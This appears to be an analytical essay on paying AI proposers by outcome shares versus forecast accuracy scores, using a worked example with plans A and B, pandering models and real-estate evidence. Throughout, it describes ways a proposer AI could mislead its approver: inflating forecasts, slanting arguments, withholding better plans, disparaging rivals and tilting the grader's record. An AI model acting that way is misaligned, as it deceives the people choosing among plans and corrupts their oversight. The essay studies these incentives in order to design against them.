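# Paying AI proposers a share of realized outcomes versus scoring their predictions

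## The two payment schemes and how to test them for an incentive to persuade

Some proposals for using advanced AI split a decision into separate jobs. Several AI systems, the proposers, each put forward a plan. A person or institution, the approver, chooses one of the plans or none, and other systems or people carry out the choice. Developers could reward each proposer with a share of what the chosen plan achieves, or according to how accurately it forecast the result. The choice of reward matters because a proposer will often know more about its plan than the approver does, and some rewards give it an incentive to use that advantage to get a poor plan approved.

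### Proposers, approvers and what payment means for an AI system

Eric Drexler, writing from Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, calls an arrangement of this kind an "open agency". He offers it as an alternative to a single AI agent that makes its own plans and acts on them. In an open agency, generative models produce many different proposals, other models critique them and help people compare them, and task-specific agents implement the selected proposal within a schedule and a budget. Most proposals are routinely discarded. One very capable model could fill several of these roles. Drexler's later *Framework for a Hypercapable World* makes the competition explicit, with planning models competing to develop better options and sharper critiques, and humans choosing with AI advice. He expects this structure of rivals and critics to produce trustworthy results even where no single component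 deserves much trust.

Whether that works depends partly on what the competing models are rewarded for, which Drexler leaves open. He does say that poorly explained plans are good candidates for rejection. That is sensible advice for an approver, but it also means a plan can win partly on its explanation, and a model can respond by getting better at explaining plans or at making them look good.

An AI system has no use for money, so "payment" here means reward, either the number that a training process uses to adjust the model or the track record developers use to decide which models to keep and deploy. According to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on what drives trained systems, reinforcement learning (training that rewards some behavior over other behavior) strengthens whatever internal patterns led to the reward. Patterns that aim at something merely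 correlated with selection also gain influence. The essay gives the example of a system that tries to get developers to say good things about it. Approval of a plan correlates very closely with selection, and it causes selection when developers reward approval directly.

So a proposer has an incentive to do something if doing it raises the expected reward. Training will tend to strengthen that behavior, but only if the model tries it. The same essay notes that many current models probably finish training without some of the cheating that their rewards favor, because they never explored it, and that habits from pretraining still have considerable influence.

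Proposers might try to sway the approver even if nobody sets out to train them on their effect on the approver. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists four ways this problem could arise for AI forecasters whose forecasts influence events. A model might search over possible forecasts and pick the one with the highest expected score. Selection outside ordinary training, such as economic competition, might favor models that sway decisions. Developers might one day build powerful models by some process other than the usual gradient updates. Or a model trained only on historical questions, where it could not affect outcomes, might keep pursuing its score after deployment, where it can. The last route seems the most relevant here, since researchers already train forecasting models on questions whose answers the models cannot affect.

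### Three rewards and one example

Suppose a project is worth 100 to the approver if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Plan A succeeds with probability 0.6 and plan B with probability 0.8. If the approver accepts neither, the project continues as before (the status quo) and succeeds with probability 0.7. Each plan has a different proposer, and only the proposers know these probabilities. On average, A yields 60, B yields 80 and the status quo yields 70, so the approver does best by accepting B and would do better to keep the status quo than to accept A.

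The simplest scheme rewards approval by giving the proposer a fixed amount, say 5, when the approver picks its plan, and nothing otherwise. Training on human ratings works roughly this way, since the model is rewarded for producing what a person (or a learned model of a person's preferences) approves of. The other two schemes are meant to replace this one.

A share payment is proportional to the value that the approver obtains from the option carried out. If the share is $c$ and the realized value is $v$, the payment is $cv$. With a share of 10%, success pays 10 and failure pays nothing, so a holder of the share can expect 6 if the approver picks A, 8 if the approver picks B and 7 under the status quo. *Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, describes the same scheme for a firm that gives an expert assets that each pay, say, $1 per unit of the firm's utility. The formula doesn't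 specify who receives the share, and different rules for this create quite different incentives. The share could go only to the proposer whose plan the approver picks, or to every proposer whatever the approver picks, and a proposer could also have to buy it.

An accuracy score pays for the forecast and nothing else. Each proposer attaches to its plan a conditional forecast $q$, the probability that the project succeeds if the approver adopts that plan. Once the result is in, write $o = 1$ for success and $o = 0$ for failure. The quadratic score is

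$$S = 1 - (o - q)^2.$$

This formula does not include the 100 that success is worth. A proposer that forecasts 0.1 for a plan that fails scores 0.99, while one that forecasts 0.6 for a plan that succeeds scores 0.84. A developer can multiply the score by any positive constant to put it on the same scale as a share.

### Why an accuracy score rewards honest forecasts

The quadratic score is a proper scoring rule. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if a forecaster maximizes the expected score by reporting the distribution from which the outcome really comes, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. For the quadratic score the proof takes two lines. Let $p$ be the true probability of success, and suppose that the forecast has no effect on what happens. Then

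$$\mathbb{E}[S] = 1 - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2$$

$$\phantom{\mathbb{E}[S]} = 1 - p(1-p) - (q-p)^2.$$

The forecast $q$ appears only in the last term, which is zero when $q = p$ and lowers the score otherwise. If the approver has already committed to plan B, its proposer can expect a score of 0.84 from an honest forecast of 0.8 and about 0.82 from an inflated forecast of 0.95. The penalty grows with the square of the error, so it is small for small exaggerations.

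Squared-error scoring goes back to Glenn Brier's 1950 work on weather forecasts, and most of the literature calls it the Brier score. Versions differ by constants. For example, Oesterheld and Conitzer use a form that equals $2S - 1$ for two outcomes, which doesn't change any of the incentives.

Researchers now use such scores directly as training rewards for language models. In *FutureWorld* (2026), agents search for information, forecast real events and receive $-(q-o)^2$ once the answer is known, which is the quadratic score minus 1. An agent that fails to give a valid probability receives −1, the lowest possible reward. Over eight consecutive days of training, accuracy on a fixed set of 500 questions generally improved. *AlphaBet* (2026) combines the negative Brier score with a penalty for badly formatted answers and includes a proof that the penalty does not move the optimum, because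 valid answers do not incur it. According to the same paper, the logarithmic score, which pays the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, is exactly proper in theory but not when programmers put a floor under the probabilities.

The choice among proper scoring rules can also affect the result. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares five proper rules as rewards, with the model, data and training budget held fixed. The model trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score and best distinguished events that happened from events that did not. The model trained on the logarithmic score had the best logarithmic score and the lowest calibration error, meaning its stated probabilities came closest to the observed frequencies. Honest prediction is optimal under all five rules, but a model trained on a finite budget does not fully reach that optimum.

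In all of these experiments, nobody acts on the forecasts. The comparison of five rules uses questions about news events in areas such as politics, business and sports, which would have turned out the same whatever the model answered. The two-line proof requires that the forecast not affect the outcome, but a proposer's forecast can, because the approver reads it to decide what to do. Craig Boutilier's *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) notes that the standard models assume an expert who cares only about the score, whereas many real experts have a direct interest in the decision their forecast will shape.

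The proof also fails if the forecast can change how the result is recorded. Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, treats this as a separate danger, since advice is supposed to influence the decision but not the record used to score it. Suppose an event has a true chance of one half. A forecaster who reports 0.6, and whose report also tilts the grader so that the *recorded* chance of success becomes 0.6, gains 0.01 on the quadratic score over an honest forecaster with an honest grader. This gain is tiny, but other payment formulas make the gain proportional to the tilt instead of to its square. An AI grader that reads the proposer's own account of how the project went is an obvious way for this to happen, and it would corrupt a share payment just as easily. The calculations with plans A and B assume that the grader measures success without any input from the proposers, so they include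 only the forecast's influence on the choice.

### Only the chosen plan has an outcome

The approver carries out only one option. If it picks B, everyone can see whether B succeeds, but nobody learns what A would have done. Oesterheld and Conitzer build this into their definition of the problem, in which compensation can depend on the expert's predictions and on what happens after the decision, but not on what would have happened after a different one. Frongillo and Kash point out in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) that a single decision yields a sample from only one of the conditional distributions the expert described, so simply applying a standard proper scoring rule does not produce truthful reports.

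A long track record is not always enough to solve this. In *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals*, Babichenko (2026) studies a simplified version in which a government decides, an opposition recommends, and the public sees only the results of what the government did. If both sides simply act on the best information they have, the public cannot tell from the record whether following the opposition would have gone better. If each side instead tries to look better informed than the other, a test that averages a score over many decisions can identify the better-informed side, provided that both commit to their choices simultaneously. If one side reacts to the other's choice, no test of this kind works in general. Even with simultaneous choices, when there are two options, no scoring test can both identify the better-informed side and secure more than half of the welfare that good decisions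 would bring, which is no more than a coin toss secures.

Both payment schemes have this problem because a rejected plan produces no result. Its forecast can't be graded for accuracy. Under a share payment, there is also no result to take a share of, so the proposer must be paid from another option's result or receive nothing.

### Two tests for a payment scheme

Let $V(x)$ be the expected value of option $x$ to the approver, and let $W(x)$ be a given proposer's expected pay when the approver picks $x$.

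The selection gain is the proposer's expected pay if the approver picks the proposer's plan, minus the proposer's expected pay if the approver picks whatever it would otherwise have picked. If the selection gain is positive, the proposer earns more when its plan is chosen, so it has an incentive to persuade the approver.

A proposer has an incentive to mislead when there are two options $x$ and $y$ such that $V(x) < V(y)$ but $W(x) > W(y)$, meaning that the proposer expects more pay, net of penalties, when the approver picks the option that is worse for the approver. If the only way to bring about the worse choice is a false forecast, and the accuracy penalty for that forecast is larger than the gain from changing the choice, the incentive disappears. Della Penna's general condition has the same structure. Advice stays honest when the score an adviser loses by misreporting is at least as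 large as what the adviser gains from the changed decision. That gain includes, among others, the gain to "a vendor who wants to win".

The incentive to mislead is the more important of the two. A selection gain is not a defect in itself, and it is desirable for the best plan. Suppose the approver estimates plan B's chance of success at 0.65 from the evidence it can see. It will keep the status quo and lose 10 in expected value. B's proposer is in the best position to correct the error by showing the approver the evidence behind the 0.8, and a positive selection gain rewards it for doing so. With a selection gain of zero, B's proposer would earn the same whether it made its case carefully or carelessly. Della Penna makes the related point, against designs that exclude an adviser's report from the decision, that good advice *should* change what the principal does. The problem arises when the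 scheme offers the same reward for pushing plan A.

The selection gain is still worth calculating because its size shows how strong the pressure is, and a large gain encourages even the proposer with the best plan to exaggerate. If B's proposer claims 0.95 and the approver believes it, the approver picks the right plan but prepares for a 5% chance of failure when the real chance is 20%. It may buy too little insurance or drop its fallback too early. The definition of an incentive to mislead does not cover this case, because the approver still chose the right plan.

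### What a proposer can distort

The forecast is the most visible thing a proposer can distort. A's proposer can claim 0.9 where the truth is 0.6. It can also leave the number alone and slant the argument by dwelling on the plan's strengths, burying a dependency that often fails, or writing with more confidence than the evidence supports. Every sentence in that argument might still be true. In Della Penna's running example, a client who wants to migrate a production computer system invites bids from AI providers. The bids include skill claims, a plan, conditional forecasts, references, caveats and proposed milestones, any of which a proposer could slant. His design converts each bid into an official record of claims and sources and keeps unsupported persuasive language out of it, but the humans who read the bid still see that language.

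A less obvious problem is that a reward for approval can distort the proposer's choice of which plan to submit. Suppose A's proposer has also found a plan with a 0.75 chance of success, which is better than the status quo but intricate and hard to explain. If the approver is likely to find plan A more convincing, the reward favors submitting A and not mentioning the other plan. The proposer has not lied, and an audit of its forecasts would find nothing wrong, but the approver never sees a plan it would have wanted to consider.

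Finally, a proposer can make rival plans look worse. A's proposer gains as much by convincing the approver that B has a 0.5 chance as by inflating its own number, provided the approver also comes to think A is better than the status quo. An accuracy score applies only to scored forecasts, so it doesn't cover what the proposer says about rivals or which plans it never mentions, unless the approver asks for forecasts on those too.

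### The baseline: a flat reward for approval

With 5 for the proposer whose plan the approver picks and nothing for anyone else, the expected payments are as follows.

| The approver picks | Expected value to the approver | Pay to A's proposer | Pay to B's proposer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 60 | 5 | 0 |
| Plan B | 80 | 0 | 5 |
| Status quo | 70 | 0 | 0 |

Both proposers have a selection gain of 5. For B's proposer, the incentive doesn't harm the choice, since the only option that pays it is also the best one for the approver. A's proposer has an incentive to mislead, because it earns 5 when the approver gets 60 and nothing when the approver gets 70 or 80. No penalty offsets the 5, because the reward doesn't depend on the forecast or the result. In Della Penna's terms, the loss from misreporting is zero, so any gain from changing the decision is enough to favor misreporting.

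The payment also does not depend on how bad the plan is. If A had a 0.1 chance of success instead of 0.6, its proposer would still gain exactly 5 from approval, while the approver's loss from picking A over B would rise from 20 to 70. Shrinking the reward does not help much. A reward of 1 would weaken the pressure on A's proposer to oversell, but it would equally weaken the pressure on B's proposer to make a good case, and A's proposer would still earn more if the approver wrongly chose A.

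The flat reward works well when the approver is a good judge. An approver that reliably recognized the best option would never pick A, whatever A's proposer argued, and a proposer could earn the 5 only by finding a plan better than every alternative. The scheme therefore depends on the approver's judgment at the moment of choice, which a persuasive proposer tries to influence. An approver that remembers past results can do somewhat better. After approving a hundred plans like A, each with a forecast of 0.9, it would have seen about sixty successes and would start to discount such forecasts. But it would not have seen that plans like B would have succeeded about eighty times.

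## A share paid only to the proposer whose plan is carried out

Suppose the developers replace the flat reward of 5 with the 10% share, and still pay only the proposer whose plan the approver carries out. This winner-only share works much like a sales commission. It is better than the flat reward, but proposers still have an incentive to mislead.

### What the share improves

The clearest improvement is in how a proposer chooses among its own plans. The flat reward gave A's proposer a reason to hold back the intricate plan, which had a 0.75 chance of success. Under the share, that plan pays 7.5 on average if accepted and plan A pays 6, so the proposer does better to submit the intricate plan as long as its chance of acceptance is more than 80% of plan A's. If the approver would accept plan A half the time, the intricate plan needs a chance of just over 40%. The proposer can still do better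 by submitting the worse plan, but in fewer cases. The share also rewards work on improving a plan, because raising the chance of success by ten percentage points adds 1 to the expected payment, while under the flat reward it would add nothing.

The share also reduces the reward for promising results that a plan is unlikely to deliver. If the approver is persuaded to accept a plan that cannot succeed, the proposer earns 5 under the flat reward and nothing under the share. A plan with a 0.1 chance of success earns 1 on average under the share instead of 5. If arguing for a plan takes any effort, a proposer with a hopeless plan has little reason to try.

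This second advantage depends on how the share treats losses. The example has no losses, because failure is worth zero. Suppose instead that a plan has an even chance of gaining 160 or losing 60, which makes it worth 50 on average to the approver. If the share can't fall below zero, the plan's proposer expects 8, as much as B's proposer expects for a plan worth 80.

### The two tests

| The approver picks | Expected value to the approver | Pay to A's proposer | Pay to B's proposer |
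|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 60 | 6 | 0 |
| Plan B | 80 | 0 | 8 |
| Status quo | 70 | 0 | 0 |

The selection gain is 6 for A's proposer and 8 for B's, so the proposer of B, the better plan, has somewhat more reason to argue for its plan. Under the flat reward, both proposers had equal reason to do so.

A's proposer still fails the second test, against both alternatives. It gains 6 if plan A displaces plan B, although the approver loses 20, and the same 6 if plan A displaces the status quo, although the approver loses 10. With an honest forecast of 0.6, plan A would lose to either alternative. With a forecast of 0.9 it might win, and the proposer faces no penalty for exaggerating because the payment doesn't depend on the forecast. The incentive to exaggerate plan A's chances is slightly stronger than under the flat reward of 5.

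B's proposer passes only because its plan happens to be the best option. If the status quo had a 0.9 chance of success, B's proposer would gain 8 by displacing it, and the approver would lose 10. In general, the proposer gains from approval of any plan with some chance of success, while the approver gains only from plans that beat the best alternative. Changing the percentage does not help, just as shrinking the flat reward did not, because A's proposer would still get nothing when its plan loses. To change the sign of the incentive, the developers would have to pay proposers from the results of other options too (a common share) or charge the winner for its share (a priced share).

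### Pandering to an approver who knows the incentives

Inflated forecasts can mislead an approver who believes them, but advice can go wrong even when the approver knows how proposers earn their reward and discounts their claims. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) studies a case where this happens even though the approver is fully rational and the adviser has good intentions about almost everything.

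In their model, one adviser knows the values of several projects. If the approver picks a project, both of them receive its value. If the approver keeps an outside option, which corresponds to the status quo, the approver receives a known value and the adviser receives nothing. The adviser and the approver therefore rank the projects identically and disagree only about the outside option. The adviser's statements are "cheap talk", meaning that the adviser can make them without penalty and the approver cannot verify them. A proposer with several plans and a winner-only share has the same preferences as this adviser, because receiving 10% of every value instead of all of it doesn't change which option it prefers.

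The paper's example has two projects whose values are independent. Project one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7, and project two is equally likely to be worth 4 or 6. Project one is worth 4 on average and project two is worth 5, so project two looks better in isolation.

Suppose that the adviser always recommends the better project. Project one is better when it is worth 7 and worse when it is worth 1, whether project two is worth 4 or 6. So if the adviser recommends project one, the approver can infer that it is worth 7. If the adviser recommends project two, the approver learns only that project one is worth 1, and project two's expected value stays at 5. Che and colleagues call project one "conditionally better-looking" because its expected value when an honest adviser recommends it is higher than project two's when an honest adviser recommends that one, although project one has the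 lower average.

If the outside option is worth 5 or less, the approver accepts either recommendation, and the adviser has no reason to lie. The approver gets the better project every time, worth 6 on average.

Suppose the outside option is now worth 5.25. If the adviser stayed honest, the approver would still accept project one, worth 7, but would reject project two, worth 5. When project one is worth 1, the adviser would then earn nothing by recommending project two and 1 by recommending project one, so it would always recommend project one. The approver would learn nothing from that recommendation, value project one at its average of 4, and reject it too.

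There is an intermediate outcome in which advice still has some influence:

| Value of project one | Value of project two | The adviser recommends |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | Project one |
| 7 | 6 | Project one |
| 1 | 6 | Project two |
| 1 | 4 | Project one with probability 0.4, project two with probability 0.6 |

In the last row the adviser sometimes recommends a project worth 1 over a project worth 4. This is the pandering. Because the adviser recommends project two less often when it is worth only 4, a recommendation of project two becomes better news. Its expected value is now

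$$\frac{6 + 0.6 \times 4}{1.6} = 5.25,$$

exactly the value of the outside option, so the approver is willing to accept project two some of the time. It accepts with probability 1/4. That number comes from the adviser's side, because the adviser mixes its recommendations in the last row only if both earn it the same, and a sure 1 equals a one-in-four chance of 4. In the third row a one-in-four chance of 6 is worth 1.5, so there the adviser sticks with project two. Project one, when recommended, is now worth 6 on average instead of 7. That is still above 5.25, and the approver always accepts it.

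As the outside option $b_0$ improves, the adviser has to pander more to keep project two acceptable. The probability of recommending the wrong project in the last row is

$$\frac{2b_0 - 10}{b_0 - 4},$$

which rises from 0 at $b_0 = 5$ to 2/3 at $b_0 = 5.5$. At that point all the false recommendations have pulled the expected value of project one down to 5.5 too. Above 5.5, neither recommendation is good enough, and the approver ignores the advice and keeps the outside option.

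In this example, a better outside option leaves the approver worse off, because the adviser has to distort more to compete with it. The approver knows how often the adviser panders and responds correctly, but its expected value still falls from 6 to 5.7 when the outside option rises from 5 to 5.25, and to 5.5 when the outside option reaches 5.5. The adviser's expected value also falls, from 6 when the approver could trust it to 4.125 when the outside option is 5.25. An approver's skepticism therefore limits how much a proposer can profit from persuasion, but it does not recover the information the proposer held.

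### Why committing to a rule in advance only reduces the pandering

The approver could do better by committing to an acceptance rule in advance. The simplest such rule is full delegation, in which the approver promises to accept whatever the adviser recommends. The adviser then always recommends the better project, and the approver gets 6, compared with 5.7 from ordinary advice. Che and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition on the distributions, delegation is better for the approver than unverifiable advice whenever that advice involves pandering. The approver can do slightly better still by committing to always accept project one and to accept project two a quarter of the time. These are the same acceptance rates as before, but because the approver is now committed to them, the adviser can tell the truth instead of mixing its recommendations to make project two credible. With an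 outside option of 5.25, this gives the approver about 6.1.

In that example, commitment removes the pandering completely, but only because each project has just two possible values. The projects are never nearly tied, so the approver can reject project two quite often before the adviser would rather switch to project one. When values vary continuously, near ties are always possible, and any difference in acceptance rates gives the adviser a reason to misreport in some of those cases.

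The best rule then allows a little pandering. Suppose the approver starts from full delegation, and an honest recommendation of project two is worth less than the outside option. The approver then gains each time it rejects project two. If it does so only very occasionally, the adviser misreports only when the two projects are nearly tied, and the loss from picking the wrong one is almost zero. So some rejection is worthwhile. But the approver should reject project two less often than it would without a commitment. Without one, it is indifferent between project two and the outside option, so it loses almost nothing by accepting project two slightly more often, and the adviser becomes noticeably more honest.

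In one of the paper's examples, project two is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1, project one is worth anything from 0.5 to 1.5, and the outside option is worth 0.9. Without commitment, the approver accepts project two about 71% of the time, and the adviser recommends it only when it is worth at least 1.4 times as much as project one. Solving the same model for the best rule gives an acceptance rate of about 98%, and the adviser recommends project two once it is about 2% better than project one. Che and colleagues prove that more complicated rules cannot improve on this kind of rule unless the approver can also use payments.

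The adviser also never gains from hiding a project whose existence it could prove, because the comparison makes whatever it recommends more credible. This somewhat eases the worry that proposers will leave some plans unmentioned. But *Online Appendices for Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2011) shows that extra information can hurt the approver. If two projects look alike at first, and the approver then learns something about which is better but nothing about how the best one compares with the outside option, it can only lose, because one project becomes conditionally better-looking and the adviser starts pandering. Reviewers who compare proposals with each other should therefore also compare them with the status quo.

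### Rival proposers are a harder case

Che and colleagues model one adviser with several projects, whereas here there are several proposers, each with its own plan. The adviser wants the approver to pick the best project, and the two disagree only about the outside option. But the proposer of plan A gets nothing if the approver picks plan B, so B is as bad for it as the status quo. Letting the adviser choose works well when there is only one, but letting A's proposer choose would be useless because it would always pick plan A.

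Unverifiable claims also carry less information. The adviser with two projects can make a credible recommendation because recommending one means giving up the other, but a proposer with a single plan gives up nothing by recommending it. Its expected pay is the chance of acceptance times 10% of the plan's value, so whatever the plan is worth, its best message is the one that makes acceptance most likely. Proposers with good and bad plans will all send that message, so a rational approver will learn nothing from it. If the approver has no other way to tell A from B and picks one at random, it gets 70 on average, the same as under the status quo.

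*Competitive cheap talk* (Li, Rantakari and Yang, 2016) analyzes two senders with one project each, who can communicate some information to the approver. But these senders share some of the approver's interests besides favoring their own projects, and a winner-only share gives proposers no such common interest. Che and colleagues conjecture in their conclusion that competition could make pandering worse, because each rival is another outside option that a proposer has to beat, and that the approver might even do better by limiting the number of rivals.

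Competition is more useful when proposers can show evidence they can't fake. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) models senders who compete by choosing how much to reveal about the quality of their proposals. Each sender reveals more as the number of rivals grows, and in the limit of infinitely many senders, all reveal everything. So whether rivalry helps the approver depends largely on how much of each proposal the approver can check. When only the winner is paid a share, the approver has good reason to ignore a forecast without evidence and ask for a test, a pilot or a source.

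### What people do when only acceptance pays

*Biased Recommendations from Biased and Unbiased Experts*, by Chung and Harbaugh, tested a simple version of the adviser's problem in the laboratory. The expert knew which of two actions was good for the decision maker, and earned money if the decision maker took either one and nothing if the decision maker took neither. When the decision maker was already leaning toward one action, experts recommended it more often, even though they earned the same from both. Decision makers partly anticipated this and were more likely to reject a recommendation of the favored action than in a symmetric version of the game. Most experts were somewhat reluctant to lie, so people pander less than the pure theory predicts. The experiment doesn't show whether a trained model would be similarly reluctant.

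Some decision makers in the experiment did not know whether the expert earned more from one of the actions. In those cases, unbiased experts tended to recommend against the action a biased expert would favor, to avoid looking biased, and decision makers did not discount this enough. Telling the approver exactly how its proposers are rewarded would at least avoid that problem.

The best-known evidence from outside the laboratory comes from real estate. An agent earns a small share of the sale price and usually knows more than the client about what the house could sell for. Suppose the agent keeps 1.5% and could raise the price of a $300,000 house by $11,100 by waiting for a better offer. The agent would receive about $167 of that for the extra work, so the agent may prefer to persuade the client to take the current offer. Levitt and Syverson (2008), in *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better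 Informed*, looked for this by comparing houses that agents sold for clients with houses that agents owned. Agents receive the full benefit of waiting when they sell their own houses. After controlling for observable features, the paper found that agents' own houses sold for 3.7% more and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer.

Agents may own better houses in ways that the data do not record. Liu, Nowak and colleagues (2020), in *Asymmetric or Incomplete Information about Asset Values?*, used the text of the listings to control for such differences, and the premium dissipated. This is a serious objection to the original estimate. An earlier version, Liu, Nowak and Smith (2018), *Does the Asset Pricing Premium Reflect Asymmetric or Incomplete Information?*, reports a premium of 3 to 4% in Phoenix and Atlanta before the text was added to the model. Controlling for the text may overcorrect a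 little, since agents write the listings, and a more careful description of one's own house could be part of the effect.

Using other data, *Asymmetric Information and Personal Affiliations in Brokered Housing Transactions* finds a smaller premium of about 1.6%, or $3,200, for sellers with a real estate license, and a similar one for their spouses, siblings and parents. The premium was larger for sellers with appraisal training and smaller where public property records were informative, which fits the idea that agents profit from knowing more. But agents and their relatives also seem to time the market well, which doesn't require misleading any client. So not all of the premium is evidence of bad advice, and 3.7% looks more like an upper bound than a best estimate.

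The comparison with proposers is also imperfect, because an agent whose client rejects an offer will usually collect a commission on a later one, while the proposer of plan A gets nothing if plan A isn't carried out. The proposer therefore has a stronger incentive than the agent to push a bad choice.

### Can reputation keep proposers honest?

Defenders of the winner-only share can reply that a proposer will face the same approver many times. If it oversells plan A, the approver will find out and trust it less next time.

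*Relational Influence* (Rantakari, 2016) models this kind of payment. In each round, an agent has one project, either good or mediocre, and receives the project's value if the principal accepts it and nothing otherwise. The principal faces a cost that varies from round to round, and wants to accept only when the value exceeds the cost. It learns the true value only of projects it accepts. If there is only one round, the agent can't communicate credibly. Over many rounds, an agent that puts enough weight on the future tells the truth, because the principal would stop trusting it after a lie.

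Suppose the values in his formulas are the chances of plans A and B, so that a mediocre project is worth 0.6 and a good one 0.8. Suppose also that the two types are equally likely and that costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Calling a mediocre project good raises its chance of acceptance from 0.6 to 0.8, which gains the agent 0.12. If the principal catches the lie, it treats every later project as average, which lowers the agent's payoff by only 0.01 per period. The loss is small because 70% of the agent's projects are still accepted, though good ones are no longer accepted more often than mediocre ones. Honesty is therefore better for the agent only if it values the next decision at least about 94% as much as the current one.

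When the agent is less patient, the principal must distort its decisions. It accepts some mediocre projects at a loss, so that the agent loses less by admitting that a project is mediocre. It may also reduce the agent's influence after rejecting a strong proposal, since the principal will never learn whether that proposal was honest. If the agent is impatient enough, the distortions hurt the principal too much and the relationship breaks down.

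Developers of AI systems can punish a proposer more harshly by retiring it. If they could commit to doing so after the first proven exaggeration, the same calculation would require the proposer to value the next decision at only about 23% of the current one. This is probably the best version of the reputation argument, but exaggeration is hard to prove. Rantakari assumes that acceptance reveals the project's true value, but the approver of plan A sees only one success or one failure, and either is compatible with a 0.6 chance or a 0.8 chance. Telling a proposer whose plans succeed 60% of the time from one whose plans succeed 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of error each way, takes more than fifty approved plans. And if training adjusts the model only according to the reward for each separate decision, later approvals don't affect how it is trained to make the current one, and reputation can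 work only through which models the developers keep.

Evidence from real estate suggests that reputation matters but does not remove the incentive. Shi and Tapia (2016), in *The Disciplining Effect of Concern for Referrals*, compared clients who were moving out of the area, and so were unlikely to refer new business to the agent, with clients who were staying. The departing clients' houses were more likely to sell, and sold faster and for less, even after accounting for those clients' greater impatience. The difference was larger for agents with more to gain from a good reputation, and smaller for clients who were better at monitoring their agents.

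Reputation also deters only the dishonesty that a proposer's record can reveal. Suppose plan A's proposer honestly forecasts a 0.6 chance of success but wins by understating the prospects of plan B and the status quo. Plan A will succeed about as often as forecast, and the proposer's record won't show that B was better.

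## What proposers are paid when their plan is not chosen

Plan A's proposer gains from misleading the approver because it earns 6 if plan A goes ahead and nothing if plan B or the status quo does. The 6 reflects plan A's value, but the zero doesn't reflect the 80 that the approver gets from plan B or the 70 from the status quo. The developers can correct this either by paying the proposer for the results of the other options or by charging it for displacing them.

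### A share for every proposer

Under a common share, every proposer receives 10% of the realized value, whichever option the approver picks.

| The approver picks | Expected value to the approver | Pay to A's proposer | Pay to B's proposer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 60 | 6 | 6 |
| Plan B | 80 | 8 | 8 |
| Status quo | 70 | 7 | 7 |

A's proposer now loses 2 if plan A displaces plan B and 1 if it displaces the status quo, so it does best to admit that its plan is the weakest option. B's proposer still gains 1 by displacing the status quo, so it has reason to show the approver the evidence behind the 0.8. In the notation of the two tests, $W(x) = cV(x)$ for every proposer. For any positive $c$, no option can then be worse for the approver and better for a proposer, so the shares that Oesterheld and Conitzer describe make an expert recommend the best action.

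The common share also removes the less visible distortions. A proposer with a better but more complicated plan gains by submitting it. Nobody gains by inventing flaws in a rival's plan, but proposers do gain by pointing out real ones. If A's proposer knew that plan B had only a 0.5 chance of success, and a warning persuaded the approver to keep the status quo, that proposer's pay would rise from 5 to 7.

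The scheme does not reward accurate forecasts. B's proposer earns 8 on average whether it claims 0.8 or 0.95, as long as the approver picks plan B and otherwise acts the same in both cases. In *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems*, Oesterheld and Conitzer count this as a drawback of shares, since the approver may also want to know what to expect.

### Why nobody may profit from failure

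Developers may want to add a critic that looks for flaws, but rewarding it when a project fails would give it a reason to keep quiet about the worst plan's flaws. If the critic receives 10 for each failure, it expects 2 under plan B, 3 under the status quo and 4 under plan A, so it does best when the approver picks plan A, the worst plan.

In finance, this critic would be a short-seller, someone who profits when an asset loses value. Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude that a mechanism for eliciting advice from several experts must not let any of them short-sell the principal's project, at least when each expert might know something that would change the decision. This rule removes one way that traders in an ordinary market correct a price that is too high. But a critic with a common share can still profit from correcting excessive optimism, since it gains 2 by moving the approver from plan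 A to plan B.

The ban has to apply to a model's total earnings, not to each reward separately. Suppose a critic has a 10% common share and also earns 15 whenever a project fails after it has filed a warning. If it always files one, its expected earnings are 12 under plan A (6 from the share and 6 from the warning) and 11 under plan B (8 from the share and 3 from the warning). The critic therefore earns the most when it files a warning about plan A and plan A is chosen anyway.

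### What a common share costs

When the approver picks plan B, a winner-only share costs 8 on average and a common share costs 16. With ten proposers, the common share would use up the whole 80. The developers could instead divide a fixed 10% among the ten. B's proposer would still have the right incentive, but it would be very weak because displacing the status quo would gain the proposer only 0.1.

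This matters less for AI systems than for human experts, because a training reward doesn't come out of the approver's 80. But the reward still carries little information about who deserved it. When the approver picks plan B, A's proposer earns as much as B's, so training also strengthens whatever A's proposer happened to do. Each proposer's contribution would show up only over many decisions, and it is harder to pick out when there are more proposers. If developers use accumulated pay to decide which models to keep, proposers that always work on the same decisions will have identical records.

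Proposers can also free-ride on one another's effort. Suppose nobody has found plan B yet, and either of two proposers could find it with a search that lowers its own reward by 0.5, perhaps because the developers deduct computing costs. If either one searches, both gain 1, so each would prefer the other to do it. If they decide independently and use the same strategy, in equilibrium each searches half the time, and in a quarter of cases neither does. With ten proposers holding the same share, nobody searches about 46% of the time. The problem can be worse when information is valuable only if every expert contributes. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that doing nothing is then an equilibrium for all of them, even if contributing takes very little effort.

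Proposers with nothing to contribute still get paid. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that this is hard to avoid in any scheme that strictly rewards good recommendations when the approver doesn't know in advance what each proposer might know. The only remedy they see is to base each proposer's share on how much the approver would pay beforehand to learn what that proposer knows. A proposer whose information is known to be worthless could then receive nothing, but somebody has to judge its worth before hearing the advice.

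### How large the shares must be when effort is hidden

In the search example, everyone knew what a search cost. Oesterheld and Conitzer ask what a principal can guarantee when it knows neither what the experts could find out nor how much effort that would take. They measure the principal's regret, which is the difference between what it would get if it could order the right research and reimburse only the costs, and what it actually gets after paying the experts. They measure value relative to what the principal could get without any research, so finding plan B would be worth 10.

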